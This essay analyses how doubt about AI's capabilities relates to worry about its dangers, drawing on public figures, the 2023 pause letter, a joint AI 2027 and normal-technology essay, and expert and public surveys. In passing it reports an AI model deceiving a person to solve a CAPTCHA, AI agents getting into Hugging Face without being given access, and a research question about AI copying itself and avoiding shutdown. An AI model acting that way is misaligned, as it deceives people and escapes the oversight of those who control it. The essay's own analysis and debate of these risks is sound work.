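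People usually state only the overall risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Musk has put it as high as 20% and that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." Someone could reach 25% by being certain that AGI will arrive and giving it a 25% chance of ending in disaster, or by giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of ending in disaster if it does. Two people who state the same overall risk can therefore disagree about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be.

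The numbers themselves are unreliable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who give such odds are reporting a "gut feeling." *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their own essays, includes one from July 2024 in which they call probabilities of existential risk too unreliable to inform policy. That criticism seems right about anyone who claims to know that the risk is 12% and not 6%. But the formula is true whatever the numbers are, so "I doubt AGI is coming" is an incomplete answer to "How dangerous is AI?"

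Well-known people hold each of the four possible combinations of doubt and worry:

| | Worried about serious danger | Mostly not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts that LLMs lead to AGI | Gary Marcus | Yann LeCun |
| Expects AI to match or surpass people soon, or thinks it already has | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Marc Andreessen |

### Marcus on mediocre AI

In March 2023, CBS asked Hinton about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, and he said it was "not inconceivable." Marcus repeated the warning on Twitter, with a thought experiment that used a figure of 1%. This surprised people who knew him as a critic of LLMs, and some speculated about what he really believed. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus replied that his beliefs hadn't changed. He still thought that LLMs had little to do with AGI and were an "off-ramp" on the road to it. He also didn't see machines rapidly improving themselves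 as an immediate possibility.

He was worried instead about what he called "MAI risk," for mediocre AI, which is unreliable but has access to the outside world and is used by huge numbers of people. He mentioned Adept, a startup that had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate any software tool, even though LLMs still made things up.

Marcus argued that power matters more than intelligence, and that power often depends on access. People of fairly ordinary intelligence have caused plenty of trouble in the past, and a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. LLMs did little harm while they were a laboratory curiosity. By 2023, criminals had heard of them, and companies were connecting them to other software and to people. OpenAI had reported that one of its models tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots. Europol,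 the European Union's police agency, had just warned that LLMs could make phishing emails more convincing and faster to write, imitate a particular person's writing style, and help terrorists with propaganda and financing.

In Marcus's worst case, terrorists using LLMs and mass propaganda set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid. He thought this might kill a great many people without wiping out humanity. He said nobody had any idea how likely it was, but that the chance wasn't zero.

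Marcus also rejected the demand that people rank the risks before working on any of them. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, and car accidents kill fewer than either, but we still treat sepsis and require seatbelts. He thought people should worry now about criminals using LLMs, and treat LLMs as practice for future systems that might be harder to control.

Marcus's argument is about the probability of a catastrophe without AGI, P(catastrophe | not A), which people who think mainly about superintelligence tend to neglect. He also expects more advanced technology to be harder to control, so P(A) still affects the overall risk. If access were all that mattered, a catastrophe would be just as likely with AGI as without it, and P(A) would drop out of the formula.

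He is right that access can make up for a lack of intelligence, but his nuclear codes example makes the two look easier to separate than they are. In his example, somebody gave the idiot the codes. OpenAI's agents were capable enough to get into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone giving them access. As AI improves, restricting the access people give it will be less of a safeguard.

Unreliability also limits some kinds of misuse more than others. Mediocre AI could more plausibly cause a wave of fraud than a pandemic, because a criminal who sends a million phishing emails can profit even if nearly all of them fail, while someone trying to make a pathogen has much less room for error.

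Marcus has remained both skeptical about AI and concerned about its risks. In June 2023, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, he said he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now," because the scenarios weren't concrete enough. He was more worried about systems that people couldn't control very well. For example, someone might use AI to manipulate the markets, Americans might blame Russia, and the dispute might escalate into nuclear war.

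In December 2025, Gary Marcus told Axios that LLMs can't really be aligned, meaning that nobody can get them to behave reliably as people intend. He said they may harm people even when told not to. His doubt about LLMs is therefore a reason for worry, because a system that can't follow instructions is both less useful and less safe. His 2026 articles in Fortune showed a similar mix of interests. In April he argued that AI won't take your job yet, and in May he complained that the United States had 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any of them.

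### Three Turing Award winners and an investor

Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award with LeCun. They are alarmed about AI, and he is not.

Hinton told CBS in the same interview that he used to think general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away and now thought it might take 20 years or less. Marcus quotes him as saying that it was reasonable to worry already, "even though it's not going to happen in the next year or two." In December 2024, Hinton told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. Bengio wrote in August 2023 that he had changed his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

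Hinton and Bengio both became more worried as they came to expect AGI sooner, like the skeptic in the last row of the table. But they must also think AGI could easily go wrong, because otherwise expecting it sooner would have been good news.

LeCun disagrees with them about LLMs and about extinction. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that he called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous." In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported his complaint that an industry is spending hundreds of billions on the false hope that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence. In May, he still said that fears of extinction were wrong, and he called them "extremely destructive" because some high school students had become depressed after reading about them (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, Axios, 2026). If so, that's a good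 reason to be careful how one talks to teenagers, but it isn't evidence that the fears are incorrect.

LeCun thinks LLMs are weak, but his calm has to rest mainly on a low P(catastrophe | A). He left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build systems that reason better than LLMs. If he succeeds, he will bring human-level AI closer. He supports a low P(catastrophe | A) by arguing that engineers needn't give AI a drive for power.

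Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is just as calm but thinks AGI is already here. TechRadar's *"We crossed that about 3 months ago"* reports that he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2026 that several companies' models had become "as smart as a person" a few months earlier. His evidence was that 99% of the time, AI gave him better answers than almost any expert he could ask. This is weak evidence of AGI, since answering an investor's questions is only a small part of what people do. But if he is right, P(A) is 1, and the total risk is the chance of catastrophe now that AGI exists.

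Andreessen and LeCun disagree about whether AI has already caught up with people, but both think the chance that it will cause human extinction is tiny. In *AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that people own and control AI, as they do any other technology. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes his argument that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a "profound category error," because AI is not a living being that evolution has prepared for a struggle to survive. LeCun makes almost the same argument.

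LeCun and Andreessen also agree about work. LeCun says the AI revolution isn't qualitatively different from earlier ones, and Andreessen compares AI to electricity and computers. Andreessen even worries that people will work too much, because many are becoming addicted to producing more with AI and are sleeping less. According to the summary of the interview *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he expects AI's effects to be overwhelmingly positive.

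Fortune (2023) reports that Andreessen accepted one of the dangers, that AI would make crime easier, and wanted people to use AI to defend against it, for example with systems that verify whether a person or an image is real. So "not worried" is a slight exaggeration even for him. His main fear was that China would win the AI race.

### Critics who don't fit the table

Bender and Gebru, like Marcus, doubt the technology and worry about its harms. But when Marcus signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, they and two of their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper published a reply criticizing it. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose how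 they had trained their systems.

Bender and Gebru are very concerned about AI risk if it includes present harms, but they look like AI risk skeptics if the question is about extinction. The formula can't represent their view at all. If a program wrongly cut off benefits for a million families, that wouldn't count as an AI catastrophe in the sense above, so P(catastrophe) wouldn't change. Bender still held much the same view in 2026, when she complained that people were calling critics like her deniers.

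Narayanan and Kapoor are hard to place because they give intermediate answers to both questions. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again rejected the label "AI skeptic" and predicted a large but slow transformation. He also said that existential threats and mass unemployment were valid things to worry about and that he was glad people were researching them.

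That is friendlier than the pair sounded in March 2023, when the title of their response to the pause letter called its dangers "sci-fi." They may not have changed their minds, since a person can think a danger deserves some research but not a global pause. Narayanan's view of recursive self-improvement has changed more clearly. In 2025 he wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk at a machine learning conference in July, he said that people should take the possibility seriously. He said the normal technology framework was correct "unless and until" something like it caused a sudden break, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

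This condition is reasonable, but he concedes a lot by adding it. The people who disagree with him most are worried about exactly that break, and his framework includes no guidance on what to do if it happens.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts half of the framework. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is changing the labor market slowly, since unemployment remains below 5% and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that looked vulnerable. But he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, partly because AI develops abilities that its makers didn't expect. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant their argument about jobs to cover misuse. AI changes the economy slowly because organizations have to adapt to it, but attackers don't have to wait for that. Whether misuse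 becomes a disaster depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

So two of the best-known people who say that AI will change the economy slowly don't think this makes AI safe.

Some people have changed their minds about the danger. In the Noahpinion post *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics blogger Noah Smith explains why he is much more worried about AI killing people than he was three years earlier. He expects AI to be very capable whether or not it proves dangerous, since even in his optimistic scenario it runs civilization and looks after people who have become mostly useless.

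### One letter, many reasons for signing

If these people want the same things done, their disagreement about AGI may not matter much. The March 2023 pause letter is a useful test because it contained a specific demand and had a very mixed group of supporters.

In a letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Only a few companies were building such systems, and the institute asked developers to work on making AI more accurate, understandable and trustworthy, so the request was not for a halt to AI research in general. The letter gained over 50,000 signatures in less than two months.

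Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Geoffrey Hinton didn't. Two months later, another group published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed that statement, and Marcus didn't. Anyone who inferred people's beliefs about AGI from the first list of signatories would have got many of them wrong.

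In *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, plus nearly all the early ones connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line," and another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he expected the letter to make an impact because of who else was signing. Others wanted to alert regulators or to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down.

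A few interviewees shared the letter's focus on existential risk. James Koppel, who founded a business that trains software engineers, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if there was even a 1% chance that it would wipe out humanity. Many were far more concerned about current problems, including misinformation, phishing, people growing attached to chatbots, low pay for workers who label data, and the power of a few large companies. Most interviewees brought up jobs.

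Some of these worries go naturally with a low opinion of the technology. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student, said that AI was nowhere near human cognition but that in many jobs it only had to be "good enough," which shows how an AI skeptic can worry about being replaced. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that developers were releasing products they didn't understand, which he called bad engineering. His complaint would apply equally if the products were much less capable than their makers claimed.

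A person's view of doomsday didn't reliably predict how much regulation they wanted either. Vardi said doomsday was "not upon us" and that people should deal with present dangers, but he was one of three respondents who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

The study can't show how common these views are. It was a course paper without peer review, about three quarters of the people the students wrote to didn't contribute, and those who answered may have had the most to say. It also leaves out everyone who shared the worries but refused to sign, such as Bender and Gebru. It does show that some experts signed without expecting an apocalypse, so signing didn't necessarily mean believing that superintelligence was imminent.

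Signing a letter takes little commitment, so people who agree on a call to slow down AI development may still disagree about a particular law.

### What the authors of rival forecasts agree on

A more demanding test came in November 2025, when Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote it with Narayanan, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Two months earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why a middle ground between the two views was hard to find, and the joint essay doesn't really offer one. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July at which participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

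Much of the agreement depends on the concept of "strong AGI," meaning systems that can learn, adapt, act on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything people do faster and more cheaply. What Andreessen calls AGI, a system that gives him good answers, would not meet this definition. Both sides agree that AI will be a more or less normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. If it arrived that soon, Narayanan and Kapoor would conclude that their own view had failed or was no longer useful.

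They agreed that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet.

One of these forecasts, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. By October 2026, OpenAI was publishing AI solutions to open problems in mathematics. The forecast may still prove correct on a strict reading, because people chose the problems and mathematics isn't laboratory science, but both sides seem to have been too cautious.

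They agreed on quite specific policies:

- **Alignment.** Nobody has solved the problem of making AI act on people's values and intentions. People should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.
- **Critical systems.** Current AI should not have autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.
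- **Auditing.** Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test systems during training as well as afterwards, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
- **Secrecy.** Rapid improvement of AI behind closed doors would be dangerous, so governments should develop the expertise to notice it.

The formula helps explain why the two sides could agree on so much. Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons lowers the chance of catastrophe whether AGI arrives or not, so a person can support it without choosing a value for P(A). Both sides also thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, because AI has real benefits and defenders can use it too.

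The two sides still disagree about when strong AGI will arrive. In the essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think strong AGI would have to learn slowly, from experience in the real world. Both sides accept that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is, but they disagree about how much.

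They also disagree about whether controlling AI is enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that measures such as restricting what a system can do will help to manage AI even if alignment remains unsolved. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems, but expects these measures to fail against AI far more capable than the people in charge of it. The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor set out to refute six theses, including the claim that control without alignment is sufficient.

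What people should spend money on depends on whether control will work. If it will, a government can concentrate on supervision and on making society harder to attack. If control will fail against strong AGI, the most urgent job is to solve alignment before anyone builds it, and slowing development might be very valuable even if it delayed strong AGI by only a few years.

In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor are far from accepting a drastic slowdown. They don't rule out extraordinary government interventions, but they want strong reasons for them. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, puts the burden on companies instead of on those who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They point out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force,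 even though enriched uranium is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI, by contrast, are widely known, and they expect rival countries to catch up with the leading models within months. They would accept milder steps, such as voluntary pre-release tests, because these could give defenders time to prepare.

Their objection works well against trying to keep a dangerous hacking tool from everyone forever. It is less persuasive to someone who expects strong AGI by 2030 and thinks control will fail, because to that person a burdensome delay that some people evade may still be better than none. In this case the disagreement about capability affects what to do, because the argument for accepting such a large burden depends heavily on P(A) and on how soon A might happen.

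## What surveys of experts and the public show

Marcus, LeCun, Hinton and Andreessen are examples of every combination of doubt and worry, but four people can't show how common each combination is. Measuring that requires asking a large group about both AI's capabilities and its dangers, then reporting how the same people answered both questions. Pollsters rarely do this, so much of the evidence is indirect.

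### Researchers who doubt current methods and still worry

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people who worked on machine learning, or had studied it at graduate level, how much they agreed with nine statements. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. But 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

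In the sample, 77% thought researchers should be concerned. At least 50% of the sample thought so but didn't agree that existing methods can produce AGI, though some of them were neutral about the methods. One respondent doubted that neural networks would ever produce AGI but warned about using them where they don't belong, such as in direct control of a vehicle. That is close to Marcus's worry about mediocre AI.

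However, the 77% figure probably exaggerates how worried these experts were. Someone who is only slightly worried could easily agree that researchers should be concerned, and 43% of the sample also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements. They may have meant that the danger deserves some professional attention but gets too much publicity.

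Field's results also include evidence that the two beliefs are linked. In the sample, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about," and this belief was highly correlated with others. But the statement combines a forecast with a judgment about priorities. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away and worries about it anyway has to disagree, so the wording itself creates some of the correlation with beliefs about danger. (Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey of AI researchers had a different fault, since he asked only about dates and drew conclusions about danger.)

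The average answers also differed by profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

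The groups with more faith in existing methods were also more worried, as one would expect if AI skepticism made people calmer. But most of the difference comes from the safety researchers, who numbered about ten at most and came mainly from a fellowship that Field had also joined. People who think powerful AI is far away and harmless rarely choose careers in preventing AI disasters, so a comparison of professions could show this pattern even if the two beliefs were unrelated among people in general. The academics are more informative because, on average, they doubted existing methods and still thought researchers should be concerned.

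Field also drew a diagram of the strongest correlations (at least 0.25). It connects the beliefs that AI will be a tool without goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The statement about existing methods isn't in the diagram, which suggests, but only weakly, that it had weaker links to beliefs about danger. The statement about AGI being too far away is also missing, despite its high correlations. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

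A poll from October 2026 had similar results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Of these, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and about 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. At least 16% must have held both views, and about a third would have if the two answers were unrelated.

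### How the question changes the answer

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a much larger sample. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the progress described above.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers estimated an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. A year earlier, the estimate had been 2047. Over the same period, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%.

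That doubling overstates the change in opinion. People tend to give round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a modest change of opinion can push the median from one to the other. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers as a whole did come to expect advanced AI sooner and to see more danger in it, as Hinton and Bengio had. But AI Impacts compared two separate samples, so its results can't show whether the people who came to expect advanced AI sooner were also the ones who became more worried.

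Forecasts of AI capability depended heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked some participants when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should be close, but the median date for every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. The same community looks fairly enthusiastic about AI on the first question and fairly skeptical on the second. AI Impacts said it wasn't clear why the gap was so large.

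Answers about danger also vary with the question. When AI Impacts asked for a probability, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power at 10% or more. When it asked which scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% chose the spread of false information and 46% chose a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

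These results are compatible. A homeowner can believe a serious fire is a real possibility, and buy insurance, while worrying mostly about the mortgage. But a journalist who saw only the 3% could conclude that researchers dismiss the danger, or from the 51% alone that they are very afraid.

Researchers who saw a large risk didn't all want the same response either. When asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of the sample chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Since about half the sample saw at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes, some of them must have preferred the current pace or a faster one. A much larger share, 72%, wanted more safety research.

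Survey results also depend on who responds. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% responded. It thinks people at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. That could affect the capability forecasts, since these employees see the newest models first, but it is harder to guess which way it would change the estimates of danger.

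*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, is an extreme case. Before the event began, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. Small changes to the question may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk probably differ from those who don't.

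### What the skeptical and concerned forecasters disagreed about

Field suggests that many experts are unworried because they don't know the arguments. In that survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and people who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and participants' views changed little whichever one they read.

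A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether arguments persuade people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much stronger test, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 "AI skeptics" and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The skeptics, who turned out to expect extremely capable AI, included nine superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The institute found the concerned group mostly through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

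For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and practiced summarizing each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. By then the skeptics could explain the case for worry, so ignorance of the arguments can't account for much of the gap.

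Doubt about AI's abilities explains almost none of the gap either, at least on the institute's main measure. The skeptics' median estimate of P(A), the chance that extremely capable AI arrives by 2100, was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. Dividing each group's median risk by its median P(A) gives about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned. These figures are only a rough guide to how dangerous each group thought such AI would be, because the calculation assumes that nearly all the risk comes from such AI and that medians can be divided this way.

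The groups did disagree about what happens after AI reaches that level. Forecasting Research Institute researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many uncommon tasks would still require people. So beliefs about capability still mattered, but this disagreement was about AI far more advanced than critics of chatbots usually discuss.

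The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The institute asked how likely a wider set of bad outcomes was in the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many skeptics thought that AI could go terribly wrong, but not soon. One said that for the skeptics "a 1% risk is a high risk," and another objected to being placed outside the group called "concerned."

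Few participants changed their minds because of the other side's arguments. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

The researchers also looked for "cruxes," questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the skeptics, who wanted demonstrations and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while a negative one would reassure the concerned group, because several years would have passed without the danger appearing. The researchers calculated that the answer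 would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups on average.

Neither AI's near-term economic effects nor progress in many of its abilities was a strong crux, even though AI skeptics and their opponents mostly argue about these. News that AI had failed to raise profits would probably have barely changed either group's estimate of existential risk.

Much of the disagreement came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so extinction within a few decades seemed very unlikely. The concerned group started from what humans have done to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that once lived on most continents. A commenter on the institute's summary said that an argument's failure to persuade a group of smart people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. This is a fair challenge, but such records are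 based mostly on questions about the next two years, so good forecasters may have no special skill at predicting 2100.

Much of the gap also comes from how the institute selected participants. It chose skeptics who had already put the chance of extinction below 1%, and concerned people it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. In the larger 2022 tournament from which it recruited the skeptics, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The 2023 study helps explain why the two groups disagreed, but it isn't useful for estimating how many people belong to either one.

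### The public expects less from AI, and less good from it

The institute also runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of April and May 2026, when all three groups answered questions about AI's abilities and its benefits:

| Group | Average expected impact by 2040 | Median date for AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years |
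|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.06 | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.89 | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Public | 7.25 | 2037 | 42.0% |

The impact scores use a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The scores include only people who had also answered the question in 2025. The public expected the slowest progress and the smallest impact, but was the least optimistic. The superforecasters expected AI to complete long software tasks soonest, and they were the most optimistic.

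If people worried about AI mainly because they thought it was powerful, we would expect the reverse. Perhaps many members of the public expect AI to be good enough to reduce the value of their work but not good enough to cure diseases. Or they may distrust the companies that will control it. The table can't show which explanation is right, or how these beliefs are related in individuals. Within the public, those who expect the fastest progress could still be the most worried.

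Pessimism also varied by topic. 58.3% of experts thought AI would make people better at making difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public. But about two thirds of each group expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, so even experts who are optimistic about AI overall have reservations about some of its effects.

The exact level of public optimism is uncertain. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio also describes, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, almost the same share as on the institute's panel. Only 17% of American adults expected this, compared with the panel's 42%. The two organizations surveyed different people at different times and may not have offered the same choices, but both found a wide gap between experts and the public.

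Asking whether AI will be positive or negative doesn't work well for someone who thinks it will be both. The psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway addressed this by including 12 positive statements and eight negative ones in their General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale. When they analyzed people's answers, the positive and negative statements formed two groups, so they recommend reporting a score for each and not combining them.

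Combining people's views of AI's benefits and dangers into one average score would hide the difference between having mixed feelings and having no opinion. For example, a person who strongly agrees both that AI has many benefits and that it is dangerous would score 5 for the benefits and 1 for the dangers on a five-point scale from hostile to favorable, for an average of 3. A person with no opinion about either would also average 3.

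The scale still doesn't separate AI skepticism from concern about AI risk. Its negative statements include that AI systems make many errors, which is a doubt about competence; that AI is dangerous, which is a worry about harm; and that organizations use AI unethically, which is a reason for distrust. Someone could get a middling negative score by agreeing strongly with any one of them. The scale measures whether people like AI, as intended, but researchers who want to count AI skeptics would need to look at the individual answers.

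### A headline and the question behind it

YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity. Among people who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

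This is hard to reconcile with the idea that worried people think AI is useless, but the 85% leaves out everyone who has never tried a chatbot, and people who expect a tool to be useless are less likely to try it. Someone can also find a chatbot helpful without believing in AGI. The 53% can't be compared with the researchers' 18.3%, because one person might choose "somewhat likely" for a 10% chance and another only for a chance above half.

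The headline is about fear, but YouGov had asked how likely people thought extinction was. The article describes a majority "calmly assenting" to the idea that humanity may not survive, which fits the question much better. Portfolio's headline, which translates roughly as "It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid," has the same fault, because the article is about probabilities that researchers gave in a survey.

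Neither the YouGov poll nor Pew's finding that only 17% of adults expected a positive effect shows that Americans are skeptical about AI. A person who expects AI to become too advanced to control may be wrong, but he isn't doubting its potential. An AI skeptic might reject "positive" because she thinks AI won't amount to much, but people who aren't skeptics might also reject it because they think AI will take their jobs or that the companies will keep all the gains.

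To count the people of each kind, a pollster could ask how likely AI is to do most office work within ten years, and then whether that would be good or bad. The pollster would need to report answers to the second question separately for people who thought it likely and people who thought it unlikely.

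## The argument that warnings about AI are a form of hype

Most Americans in YouGov's poll thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Some critics think this belief is good for AI companies, and that people who warn of an AI catastrophe are in effect advertising the product. Their argument runs like this:

1. Anyone who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe assumes that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
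2. AI companies benefit when people believe this.
3. The warnings also draw attention and regulation away from present harms.
4. So people who warn of catastrophe and people who promote AI are spreading the same hype.

Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and serve to attract money, attention or power. The second premise covers only money and power, so a critic who calls a warning hype also has to show that it goes beyond the evidence.

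### From criti-hype to *The AI Con*

Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He was complaining about critics who believe a company's claims about its product but describe the results as terrible instead of wonderful. For example, critics who said that social media platforms could control people's behavior were repeating roughly what the platforms told advertisers. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes a 2024 follow-up in which Vinsel complained that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now.

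Vinsel's advice amounts to checking that a product works before warning people about what it will do. That is sensible, but it doesn't make every warning hype, since some products do work.

Gebru, Bender and two co-authors made a similar criticism of the March 2023 pause letter. In their reply (DAIR, 2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as ways to tell synthetic media from real media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" misleads people about who is responsible. Someone who thinks a chatbot has a mind may trust it too much, and may blame it for its mistakes instead of the company that built it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that one co-author, Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell on Riley's list), also complained that the letter's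 narrative benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors include Elon Musk's foundation.

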